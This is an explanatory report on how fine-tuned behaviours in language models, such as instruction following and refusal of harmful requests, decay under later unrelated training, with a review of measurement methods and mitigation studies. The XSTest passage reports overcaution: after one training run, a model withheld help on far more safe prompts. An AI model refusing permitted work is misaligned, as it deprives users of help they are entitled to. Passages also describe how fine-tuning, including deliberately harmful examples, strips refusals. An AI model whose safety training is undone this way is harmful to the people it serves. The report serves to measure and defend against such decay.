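# How Fine-Tuned Behaviours in Language Models Decay Under Later, Unrelated Training

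## What does it mean for a trained behaviour to decay, and how is it measured?

A trained behaviour decays when later training weakens it, even though nothing in the new material contradicts it. A large language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, is trained in stages. One very long stage teaches it language and most of its factual knowledge. Shorter stages then teach it particular behaviours, such as following instructions, refusing to help with a crime, or keeping to the voice of a character. Training seldom ends there. A law publisher or a hospital may train the finished chat model further on its own material, and the earlier behaviours often decay as a result. This is easy to miss, because people who train a model for a new task often check only whether it has learned that task.

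### The stages of training

In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across a huge body of text by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but often needs a carefully written prompt to give a usable answer.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The developers collect requests with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, token by token. Training drives down this quantity:

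loss = − Σ log p(token *t* of the example | the request and the example's tokens before *t*)

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on its own answers instead of on examples. A reward function scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a related method that needs less compute, trains on stored pairs of a better and a worse answer. Continued pretraining uses next-token prediction on plain documents, as pretraining does, but starts from a model that has already had some training.

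All these methods change the same weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives the basic step as θ_new = θ_old − η∇L_B(θ_old). Each step moves the current weights θ a short distance, scaled by η, in the direction that lowers the loss L_B on the new data B. The formula does not include the loss on the old data. An adapter such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. But the finished model runs on the sum of the two, as Abro and Tahir (2026) point out in *Spectral Unforgetting*, so older behaviours can still degrade.

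"Original training" means the fine-tuning that taught the behaviour, and "later training" means any training after that with a different aim.

### Catastrophic forgetting, and how decay differs from it

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 addition facts that involve the number one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9). Once the network knew them all, they trained it on the 17 facts that involve two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on the twos. They fell to 1% after five more rounds and to zero by the fifteenth. This forgetting is called "catastrophic" because people forget gradually by comparison. French attributed it to the single set of shared weights that also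 allows a network to generalise.

Early researchers already suspected that a network might still retain a fact when it gave the wrong answer. Their first test was strict, counting a fact as forgotten if any of the network's outputs missed its target by more than 0.5. Hetherington and Seidenberg then added a "savings" test, using an idea from Hermann Ebbinghaus's studies of human memory. They retrained the network on the old facts and timed how long it took to relearn them. Networks that had apparently forgotten everything often relearned very quickly, though some networks in later studies did not.

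A model can stop recalling a fact without having lost it permanently. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then only on new invented people. Recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly came back, although those facts never reappeared in the training data, so the first collapse cannot have erased them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes forgotten knowledge as destroyed and irrecoverable without retraining, which is wrong as a general statement.

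The addition facts and the biographies are both knowledge. Most research on forgetting in language models has also studied knowledge, specifically what the model learned in pretraining. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tabulated 13 earlier studies of forgetting after pretraining. Nine measured factual knowledge, while only two measured instruction following and two measured willingness to answer. This report is about the behaviours that fine-tuning adds, which have been studied less.

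A fine-tuned behaviour has a natural floor, which is whatever the base model did before fine-tuning, and a sensible measure of decay has to account for it. Published averages often combine the loss of fine-tuned behaviours with the loss of abilities learned in pretraining. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) averages nine categories of earlier ability. These include general knowledge and commonsense reasoning, which come mostly from pretraining, as well as instruction following and the refusal of harmful prompts, which come mostly from fine-tuning.

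### Retention

Retention is the share of the original training's effect that survives the later training:

retention = (score after later training − score before original training) ÷ (score after original training − score before original training)

Suppose a model scores 30 on an instruction-following test before fine-tuning, 80 after it, and 65 after later training on something else. Fine-tuning added 50 points, of which 35 remain, so retention is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70. The model has lost 30% of the effect, although its raw score fell by only 19%. If the model had scored 60 before fine-tuning, the raw score would still have fallen by 19%, but only 5 of the 20 added points would remain, and retention would be 0.25.

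The formula also works for scores where lower is better. If a base model answers 90% of harmful requests, the chat model 10% and the retrained chat model 30%, retention is (30 − 90) ÷ (10 − 90) = 0.75. Retention is zero when the score has returned to the base model's level. It is negative if later training leaves the behaviour weaker than it was in the base model, and above one if later training makes it stronger than it was in the chat model.

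Abro and Tahir use a ratio of the same form, "% preserved", to measure how much of a fine-tuning gain survives when they repair a damaged model. They compute it only for tests on which fine-tuning had raised the score by at least three points. This is wise because a one-point error in the final score shifts retention by about 0.33 when the original gain was three points, but by only 0.02 when it was fifty.

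A more common obstacle is that many papers don't report the model's score before its original training, which is needed to calculate retention. Their first measurement is of the finished chat model, which they confusingly call the "base". Thede and colleagues, for example, report every result as a percentage change from the chat model as released. They grade a fall of 1 to 5% as minor, 5 to 10% as moderate, 10 to 20% as major and anything larger as catastrophic. The fall from 80 to 65 would be "major" on that scale whether retention was 0.70 or 0.25.

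### The measures in use

The usual test of instruction following is IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Researchers can count either the prompts in which the model met every instruction or the individual instructions it met, and they can apply the checks strictly or forgive stray formatting. Abro and Tahir average all four scores. IFEval scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, though before-and-after differences within one paper usually are.

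Safety behaviour can be measured by the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines, or by the unsafe-answer rate, which is the share it answers. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both, so Abro and Tahir also use XSTest, which includes 250 safe prompts that look dangerous. After they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to pick out correct answers to encyclopedia questions, its refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 97% to 100%. The share of safe prompts on which it withheld full help also rose, from 2.8% to 15.6%, or from 7 prompts to 39. The model had become worse at telling harmful requests from safe ones, which the refusal rate on harmful prompts alone would not have shown. Abro and Tahir's third safety test, StrongREJECT, grades how harmful each answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, so it can detect when a model refuses as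 often as before but gives more dangerous help when it does answer.

KL divergence measures change without any notion of good or bad. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible continuations:

KL(earlier ‖ later) = Σ p_earlier × ln(p_earlier ÷ p_later)

Suppose the earlier model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90% of the time and the later model does so 60% of the time. If we group all other openings together, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It is zero for identical models. Swapping the two models changes the figure to 0.31, so a paper has to state which direction it used. KL divergence detects shifts too small to change any test result, but it does not distinguish a lost refusal from a harmless change of phrasing.

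For now, decay has to be measured by testing the behaviour, even though measuring how far the weights have moved might seem simpler. Joshi and colleagues tried three different measures of that distance and saw no noticeable difference between training runs that ended in catastrophic forgetting and runs that did not.

The finest-grained method in use compares a model's answers to each question before and after training. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) applied it to nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of training. They count the questions that turn from right to wrong and, separately, those that turn from wrong to right. The change in the average score is only the difference between the two counts, so it can be small even when both are large. In *Synthesis by Design* (2025),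 fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Qwen-2-7B on a mathematics test from 46.2% to 39.7%, a fall of 6.5 points. In that test, 9.1% of the questions turned from right to wrong, which implies that about 2.6% turned from wrong to right.

On multiple-choice tests some of these turns are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model which does not know an answer picks evenly among the *k* options. Lucky guesses then make up (1 − accuracy) ÷ (*k* − 1) of all questions, and the share that turns from right to wrong by luck alone is

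(1 − accuracy before) ÷ (*k* − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose a test has four options per question, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and one question in ten turns from right to wrong. Luck then accounts for 0.2 ÷ 3 × 0.3 = 2% of questions, and subtracting it leaves 8%. (The paper's text gives about 6% for this case, which does not follow from its formula.) The correction does not cover the noise that arises because Harmon and colleagues let the models sample their answers with some randomness. A question that a model gets right half the time will turn from right to wrong in a quarter of repeat tests, even with no training in between.

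### Can, will and how

Thede and colleagues built CapTrack because they thought accuracy scores did not measure most of what users notice. The suite uses 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted ideally | Factual questions, mathematics, work in other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Refusing or answering, coverage, length and formatting of answers |
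| HOW | How reliably the model carries out instructions and keeps to required formats | IFEval, valid output formats, tool calls, consistency over several turns |

Refusal belongs to WILL and instruction following to HOW, so most of the behaviours that fine-tuning adds fall outside CAN, the group that older studies measured. The division is useful because losses differed between kinds of behaviour. After SFT on a mixture of legal and general examples, Llama models lost on average 4.3% on knowledge and skills, 13.5% on instruction following and 41.3% in their use of formatting such as bullets and tables. Qwen models lost 2.1% on instruction following and 6.9% on formatting. Model size made no consistent difference.

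Some users would welcome a 41% drop in bullet points, which is a different sort of change from a 41% drop in refusals. Thede and colleagues concede that part of what they count as forgetting is a trade-off that depends on the application. CapTrack is therefore best read as a way to detect change, and someone who knows what the model is for has to judge whether that change is harmful.

### How the numbers mislead

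An average over several tests is the most misleading measure of decay. When Abro and Tahir trained Qwen3.5-4B on medical exam questions, its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The mean over their nine tests fell only from 64.0 to 56.4, partly because of large gains on other tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short scene and where the score rose from 50.6% to 87.8%. Averaging can also make a safety limit look stricter than it is. Joshi and colleagues sometimes allow a model to lose at most two points on their nine-category average, so a model could pass after losing 18 points on refusal if its other eight scores didn't change.

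Choosing a few well-known tests instead of averaging many can also miss decay. In the CapTrack study, legal training changed the scores of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model by only +0.4% on a standard knowledge test and +0.7% on IFEval, but its performance in other languages dropped by 16.4%.

A model may also still have an ability but fail to give an answer the test can read. Harmon and colleagues found models trained on code that wrapped their answers in Python, and other models that replied with a number where the test required a letter. A grading program marks these answers wrong, as it does answers that hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion. Consistent with this, Joshi and colleagues found that most of the loss in their experiments came from tests that require written output (code, mathematics, IFEval, the safety prompts), while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable.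 This comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of tests differ in subject as well as format. Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same ability in both formats to separate lost knowledge from trouble producing an answer. It is less clear how to do this for a behaviour like refusal, since producing the refusal is the behaviour.

Finally, the measurements themselves can vary. Many behavioural tests use another language model as the grader, and if the grader changes between the first measurement and the second, so does the score. CapTrack relies on such graders for 14 of its 52 metrics. When Thede and colleagues compared ten graders, the graders' estimates of the change in a model had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points on average. That is small compared with a loss of 13%, but not compared with a loss of 2%. Abro and Tahir measured a drift of about one point in either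 direction in their own set-up and disregard any change below three points.

The choice of test questions also adds error. The standard error is about two points for a score of 65% on 541 prompts, and about five points for a score of 60% on 97 problems (the size of one of Joshi and colleagues' test sets). Giving both versions of a model the same questions reduces this error, but comparisons between papers that used different questions don't have that advantage.

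### Unrelated and opposing training

In 1959 the psychologists Barnes and Underwood asked people to learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then to learn the same syllables with different adjectives. To get the second list right, a learner has to stop giving the first answer. McCloskey and Cohen tried this kind of task on neural networks, and also tried addition, where new answers do not conflict with old ones. Learning that 2+7 is 9, for example, does not change the answer to 1+7. According to French, the networks' old knowledge collapsed on both tasks.

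A model can lose a trained behaviour through either opposing or unrelated training. Opposing training uses examples that contradict the behaviour, as when someone trains a chat model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The model then stops refusing because the examples trained it to comply. If the training is unrelated, on algebra or news articles for instance, any loss of refusals is a side effect. A study that removes refusals with a few harmful examples therefore shows how easily an adversary can undo safety training, but it is weak evidence of what will happen when a hospital trains a model on its discharge notes.

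To tell whether a behaviour decayed or was trained away, one can check whether the later training data contains situations where the behaviour would apply but the target answers depart from it. This check is not always conclusive, because data on an unrelated topic may still teach the model a different form of answer. If the legal examples in the CapTrack study were plainer than what Llama would have written by default, then the 41% fall in formatting was at least partly learned from those examples, and it would be wrong to call it decay.

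New training data can push a model in a consistent direction even when it contradicts nothing the model learned earlier. Palit and colleagues used new facts that did not conflict with the old ones, and varied only how the new answers were distributed relative to the old answers. When the new answers resembled those of one group of old facts, recall of the other group collapsed. When they were spread over both groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily.

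## How much instruction-following is lost when a chat model is trained on plain documents?

A company that wants a chat model to know its manuals or this year's news can continue pretraining it on those documents. In most experiments, this weakens the model's habit of following instructions, even though plain documents contain no requests or replies that would contradict it. Measured losses on IFEval range from 0 to 40 points. Much of that variation seems to come from how hard the developers trained the model (mainly the learning rate, which scales each step), and less from how much text they used.

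### News articles and Llama 3

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, ran one of the first systematic tests. They collected about two million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, recent enough that the models had not seen them. They trained both the base model and the finished chat model of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion tokens of this text.

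The paper reports that the chat model lost 5.7 points in instruction following after 100 million tokens and 10 points after a billion. These figures understate the damage, because the instruction-following score also averages in GSM8K and two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. On IFEval alone, the average of the four scoring methods fell from 44.6% to 37.4% after 100 million tokens, 36.1% after 500 million and 31.7% after a billion. The base model scored 14.0%, so the chat model retained 0.76, 0.72 and 0.58 of its original lead over the base model.

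Some other abilities held up well. The chat model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.5%, and its average on commonsense and science questions stayed at 75%. Jindal and colleagues scored GSM8K in two ways. Accuracy fell by 7 points over the billion tokens under lenient scoring, where the right number can appear anywhere in the answer, and by almost 20 under strict scoring, which also requires a set format. The two scores were equal at the start, but by the end the model reached the right number in the wrong format on about one problem in eight, even though each prompt included five solved examples.

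Jindal and colleagues conclude that base models are less prone to this kind of forgetting. The IFEval results can't support this conclusion, because the base model's score was already too low to fall much (it went from 14.0% to 14.7%). GSM8K is a fairer comparison, since the base model could solve half the problems. The base model lost 2.5 points under lenient scoring and 10 under strict scoring, while the chat model lost 7 and 20. As a share of the starting score, however, the strict losses are not far apart, at 21% for the base model and 26% for the chat model.

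They advise training the base model on the documents and then adding the weight changes from instruction training. Developers still do this. Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) build on the same idea in *DKL*, and say they avoid training the chat model directly because it would lose instruction following.

### Which skills fall

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, compared the skills a chat model gains from fine-tuning with its other skills. They trained four chat models on two sets of documents, with one pass through each. The first set holds 5,000 invented news passages about changes in the world. Many contradict facts the models had learned, but the passages don't conflict with following instructions, so the training still counts as unrelated to IFEval, which tests instruction-following.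 The second set, BioASQ, holds 3,226 biomedical texts.

The models learned from the news. On multiple-choice questions about it, their scores rose by 15 to 25 points. IFEval scores (in %) moved as follows:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | After news | After biomedical texts | Retention after news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 85.3 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.9 | 0.70 |
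| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 0.37 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the loss on the news set as roughly 8 to 15 points, although Llama lost 17. Llama still kept the largest share of the gain from its original training, because it had started from a very low score. Qwen2.5-7B lost fewer points, but they made up nearly two-thirds of its gain.

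The biomedical texts did much less harm than the news. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to a smaller "domain shift", meaning that the models had less to learn because they could already answer 68 to 79% of the biomedical questions. But the difference may partly reflect the learning rate. For each model and document set, they used the rate that taught the most, and for three of the four models that rate was two to four times lower on the biomedical texts. Only Qwen2.5-3B had the same rate on both, and it lost 8.3 points on the news and 1.8 on the biomedical texts, so the documents themselves probably matter.

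Scores in competition mathematics and Python programming fell along with instruction following. Qwen2.5-7B lost 25 points in mathematics, half of its score, after training on the news passages. Scores on four other tests, which cover reasoning puzzles (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) and multi-step stories (MuSR), mostly changed by less than five points. The exceptions were all in Qwen3-8B, which lost 7.8 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.5 on MuSR but gained 6.5 on BBH.

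This division matches what post-training (all the training after pretraining) had done earlier. It had raised instruction following, mathematics and programming by 16 to 70 points, and the other four skills by about 5 points at most. Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore calculated two numbers for each skill:

gain from post-training = chat model's score − base model's score

loss in later training = chat model's score − score after the documents

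Across the seven skills, the correlation between gain and loss was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama and 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B. The reported summary figure of about 0.9 describes these three models. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.56.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With seven skills in two clusters, it mostly reflects that one cluster fell and the other didn't. It is little help in predicting how much a particular skill will lose. Post-training had given Qwen2.5-7B almost the same gain in all three vulnerable skills (22 to 24 points), but their later losses ranged from 9 to 25 points. Gain and loss are also both calculated from the chat model's score, so a chance error in that score shifts both in the same direction and slightly inflates the correlation. The published correlations use only the news results. The same calculation on the biomedical results gives about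 0.71 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.12 for Llama, 0.80 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B.

### Does the model return to its base?

Padmanabhan and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that fine-tuning systematically moves a model back towards its pretrained state. But the base models are worse than the chat models at instruction following, mathematics and programming, so falling scores in these skills could come from either this reversion or any other kind of damage. Skills where the base model was better than the chat model are more informative.

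In the two clear cases for Qwen3-8B, training the chat model on the news moved its score in opposite directions. On BBH, the base model scored 56.5% and the chat model 47.4%, and the training raised the chat model's score to 53.9%, most of the way to the base model's. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 47.4% and the chat model 34.7%, and the training lowered the chat model's score to 26.9%.

The Llama 3 results from Jindal and colleagues are also mixed. On HellaSwag, the base model scored 79.2%, the chat model 75.8%, and the chat model after training on a billion tokens of news 77.8%. The rise after news training may be reversion toward the base model, or it may have happened because HellaSwag tests how well a model picks the most likely continuation of a text, which training on any well-written text might improve. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, post-training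 had raised the score from 43.9% to 51.7%, and it was still 51.7% after the news training.

Instruction-following usually falls towards the base model's level, but it can fall further, which would not happen if the model were simply returning to its earlier state. In one variant of their experiment, Padmanabhan and colleagues had each model rewrite the documents in its own words before training on them. This cut Qwen3-8B's IFEval score from 85.5% to 49.9%, 12 points below its base model's score.

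### Learning the same documents at a lower cost

The losses in the table come from the learning rates at which the models learned the most. Padmanabhan and colleagues also searched for settings that lowered scores on IFEval, mathematics and programming by no more than about five points each. With ordinary next-token training at these lower rates, the IFEval loss on the news set shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and the models still gained between two-thirds and nine-tenths as much knowledge as before. Lowering the learning rate is probably worth trying before anything more elaborate.

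The method they propose, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), changes the training target. It starts with two copies of the chat model, a frozen "teacher" and a "student" to be trained, and handles each document in three steps:

1. It picks five sentences from the document.
2. The teacher reads everything that comes before a chosen sentence and then assigns probabilities to each token of that sentence. The student does the same without seeing the earlier text.
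3. Training adjusts the student to reduce KL(teacher ‖ student), the gap between the two sets of probabilities.

Suppose a passage opens by reporting that a museum has moved to Leeds, and a later sentence mentions "the museum's new home in Leeds". The teacher has the opening in its context and predicts "Leeds". The student doesn't see the opening, so it can match that prediction only by storing the fact in its weights. The student is trained to match what the chat model would have predicted if given the facts, rather than the exact wording of the document, as in ordinary training. Padmanabhan and colleagues expected this to disturb the student's other behaviours less.

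Under the five-point limit, DiSC taught the four models more than ordinary training did, with about the same loss of instruction-following. Their average score on the news questions rose from 20% to 42% with DiSC and to 35% with ordinary training, while their IFEval scores fell by an average of 3.5 and 3.0 points respectively. When Padmanabhan and colleagues trained Llama for maximum knowledge instead, DiSC raised its score on the news questions to 49.5% but lowered its IFEval score by 10 points. Ordinary training had brought Llama to 35.1% on the news questions and lowered its IFEval score by 17 points.

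Several standard ways of restraining the training had mixed results. For Qwen2.5-7B on the news set, ordinary training lowered the instruction-following score by 14.9 points. A penalty on KL divergence from the original model reduced the drop to 10.9 points. An adapter reduced it to 4.8, but the model then answered 35.6% of the news questions correctly instead of 40.9%. Rewriting the documents in the model's own words increased the drop to 16.8.

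In these experiments, the shift in a model's predictions on the training documents, measured as KL divergence, did not reliably predict how much instruction-following it lost. For Llama and Qwen2.5-7B, a larger shift went with a larger IFEval loss on the news set (correlations of 0.22 and 0.51) but a smaller loss on the biomedical texts (−0.54 and −0.55). Each correlation is based on only six training runs.

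### Company documents and a recovery step

The largest loss appears in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a post by Thinking Machines, an AI company that wanted an assistant with knowledge of its internal documents. The company started from Qwen3-8B and tested the model at each stage on questions about the company and on IFEval.

| Stage | Company questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 18% | 85% |
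| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's knowledge of the company but nearly halved its IFEval score, to 45%. That is well below the 62% that Padmanabhan and colleagues measured for the base version of the same model. The two groups' test set-ups may differ, but their scores for the chat model are within a point of each other, so the gap is probably real.

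In the next run, Thinking Machines mixed in chat examples. It took requests from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data, and had Qwen3-8B answer them before the document training began, so the model trained on its own earlier behaviour alongside the documents. This prevented most of the loss but left the model with somewhat less knowledge. No mixture preserved the full IFEval score, and neither did using an adapter.

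Even training on chat examples alone lowered IFEval scores. Thinking Machines confirmed this with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which got worse at following instructions when trained on its own unedited answers. Plain documents therefore don't cause all of the loss in these experiments. The company's explanation is that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each training step moves the model a little, and the stored answers gradually stop being typical of it.

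The recovery step was designed to avoid this. The retrained model writes fresh answers to the Tulu 3 requests, and the original Qwen3-8B calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The training signal for a token is

reward = log p_original(token) − log p_retrained(token)

If the retrained model gave a token a probability of 50% and the original would have given it 5%, the reward is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. On average this reduces KL(retrained ‖ original). The answers always come from the current model, so they cannot become outdated. The original model stays fixed as the target.

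This stage used no company documents, yet the score on company questions rose from 36% to 41%. The model must already have contained some knowledge that its answers did not show, which suggests that weak instruction following had also lowered its score on the knowledge test. It may also have lowered the 43% scored by the model trained only on documents. Thinking Machines reports the recovery step only for the 70/30 model, which had lost 6 points, so the experiment does not show whether distillation could repair a loss of 40 points.

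This step was less successful in an outside test. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning the model on narrow skills such as tool use. It restored only part of what the model had lost on six general tests, including IFEval.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that plain documents are worth training on when the collection is small. It used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025. The model answered 9% of questions about the articles with every detail correct after training on the raw text, and 80% after training on question-and-answer pairs made from it. The pairs contained about five times as much text, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

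### Larger models, other languages and other tests

Jindal, Padmanabhan and Thinking Machines all found that plain documents weaken instruction following, but their document experiments used models of only 3 to 8 billion weights. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues tested the 7- and 13-billion-weight chat versions of OLMo 2, an open model. They trained each copy on 200 million tokens of raw text in one of five languages, including Nepali, Hausa and Igbo. Averaged over the languages, the English IFEval score fell from 67.5% to 45.6% for the smaller model and from 76.3% to 44.8% for the larger. The smaller model's MMLU score fell only from 61.8% to 58.0%. It still scored 64.5% on IFEval when trained on only 20 million tokens of Igbo.

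Some of this loss happened because the documents were in languages other than English. Models adapted with two of the milder training methods that Yamaguchi and colleagues compared sometimes mixed languages in their answers. One, asked in English how to look after a wooden table, replied in a mix of English and Igbo. These models had learned to write in another language, which is closer to learning a competing habit than to decay.

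The evidence for a much larger model is only indirect. Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging*, trained a chat model of 70 billion weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly company filings to the US financial regulator. The model's scores fell on all four groups of general tests, while its ability to predict ordinary text improved. The researchers did not run IFEval, and their tests mainly measure knowledge and reasoning. The results therefore show that a model of this size can lose abilities when trained on documents, but not how much instruction-following it loses.

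IFEval tests only instructions that a program can check. Yamaguchi and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges whether an answer is better than one from GPT-4. The smaller OLMo model's win rate fell by two-thirds, from 32.6% to 10.4%, while its IFEval score fell by one-third. A model's answers may therefore lose more of their usefulness than the drop in its IFEval score indicates.

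The scores also depend heavily on how the test presents its prompts. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored at most 55% on IFEval in tests by Jindal and colleagues and 85% in tests by Padmanabhan and colleagues. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the model's chat template, the markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Jindal and colleagues may not have used it, which would explain the low score. If so, they measured the loss outside the chat model's normal setting, and the loss in an ordinary conversation could be larger or smaller.

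## How much do refusals and other safety behaviours weaken under ordinary task training?

Harmless task training usually makes a chat model answer somewhat more harmful requests, but estimates of the increase vary widely. For one Llama model trained on the same school mathematics problems, the published share of harmful requests answered ranges from 7% to 39%, compared with 5 to 7% before training. Differences in the tests and graders probably explain part of that gap. Other safety behaviours can weaken too. Discretion about private information has fallen by about a fifth in models whose handling of harmful tasks hardly changed.

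### The chat models of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They made one pass through each collection and, for Llama, used the officially recommended settings. GPT-4 then graded each model's answers to harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst grade.

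"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" (Qi et al., 2023) measured the share of harmful requests that drew harmful answers before and after ordinary task training. Training on the Alpaca dataset raised that share from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Training on another dataset, Dolly, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Llama reached 18.8% after training on conversations about images.

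After training on Alpaca, Llama gave the worst possible answer to 16.1% of harmful requests, up more than fifty-fold from 0.3%, but its retention may have been as high as 0.84. Only an upper limit can be calculated, because Qi and colleagues compared the retrained models with the chat models and not with the base models. The limit assumes that base Llama would have given the worst possible answer to every harmful request, which makes retention (16.1 − 100) ÷ (0.3 − 100). If it would have done so for only half of them, retention would be 0.68. The upper limit for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 0.72.

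After fine-tuning on any of the datasets, both models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests. Qi and colleagues suspected that the original safety data had covered these subjects less well, though they could not rule out pretraining as the cause. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more.

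Whether this counts as decay is debatable. The instruction data contained nothing harmful, but the assistant complied in nearly every example, so the models may have learned a broad habit of compliance. The loss may also depend on how closely the later data resemble the safety data.

Later researchers confirmed the basic result but found it hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large swings in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the set-up.

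### Safety training first or last

Developers usually give a model its safety training before customers train it on a task. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the reverse order would do less damage. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on two tasks in succession, for 100 steps each. One task taught a skill: answering school science questions (ARC), answering commonsense questions with five options (CommonsenseQA), or accepting or rejecting commonsense statements (CommonsenseQA 2.0).

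The other task taught a safety behaviour. In ToxiGen, the model has to say whether a statement about a social group is toxic. BBQ has multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer, such as whether the rich or poor people in a neighbourhood use drugs. The right choice is often "can't answer". SaFeRDialogues teaches graceful replies to a user who has objected to something offensive.

Their measure is a simple difference in accuracy:

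forgetting = accuracy on the first task before the second task − accuracy on the first task after it

In all nine pairings of a safety task with a skill, the safety task lost more when trained first than the skill did when trained first. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for skills. Three pairings account for four-fifths of the safety losses: BBQ followed by ARC (43 points), BBQ followed by CommonsenseQA (47 points), and ToxiGen followed by CommonsenseQA 2.0 (38 points).

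These results are limited evidence about refusals, because none of the tasks tests refusal. Ung and colleagues chose a base model because a chat model's refusals would have interfered with the experiment. The BBQ losses also have a plausible explanation other than decay. Every ARC and CommonsenseQA question has a right answer among its options, so training on them may have taught the model always to pick a definite answer, which is wrong whenever BBQ's text doesn't give enough information to choose one.

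Measuring losses in percentage points also exaggerates the contrast between safety and skill. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing scores about 50%, the model reached 61%, then fell to 52% after training on ToxiGen. With the training order reversed, ToxiGen accuracy fell from 91% to 53%, also close to guessing. Both drops erased most of the model's lead over guessing, but ToxiGen's was larger in points because its accuracy started higher.

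Ung and colleagues then asked whether the loss fell equally on all social groups:

biased forgetting of a group = forgetting for that group − forgetting overall

On ToxiGen, the largest loss was on statements about Muslims, whichever skill was trained second. After training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, accuracy on these statements fell by about 48 points, 10 more than the average. After ARC, it fell by about 14 points, twice the average. Losses on statements about Jewish people and Native Americans were among the five largest of the 13 groups each time. Some group will always have the largest loss, even by chance, so the repeated pattern is better evidence of a real difference than the size of any one gap. But the runs used the same starting model and test statements, so a few hard statements about one group could also produce this pattern.

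The researchers looked for a cause in the shape of the loss. Suppose training on the first task ends near a minimum, and later training moves the weights by Δθ. The rise in the first task's loss is then about

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ, which is at most ½ ρ ‖Δθ‖²

Here H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and ρ is the curvature in the sharpest one. The same movement of the weights can do more harm to a behaviour with a sharper minimum. ToxiGen and BBQ had much sharper minima than the skills, while SaFeRDialogues did not and lost little. Across the six tasks, sharpness accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting. Six tasks are too few to confirm the explanation, but it fits the finding by Joshi and colleagues that the distance the weights move does not by itself predict forgetting.

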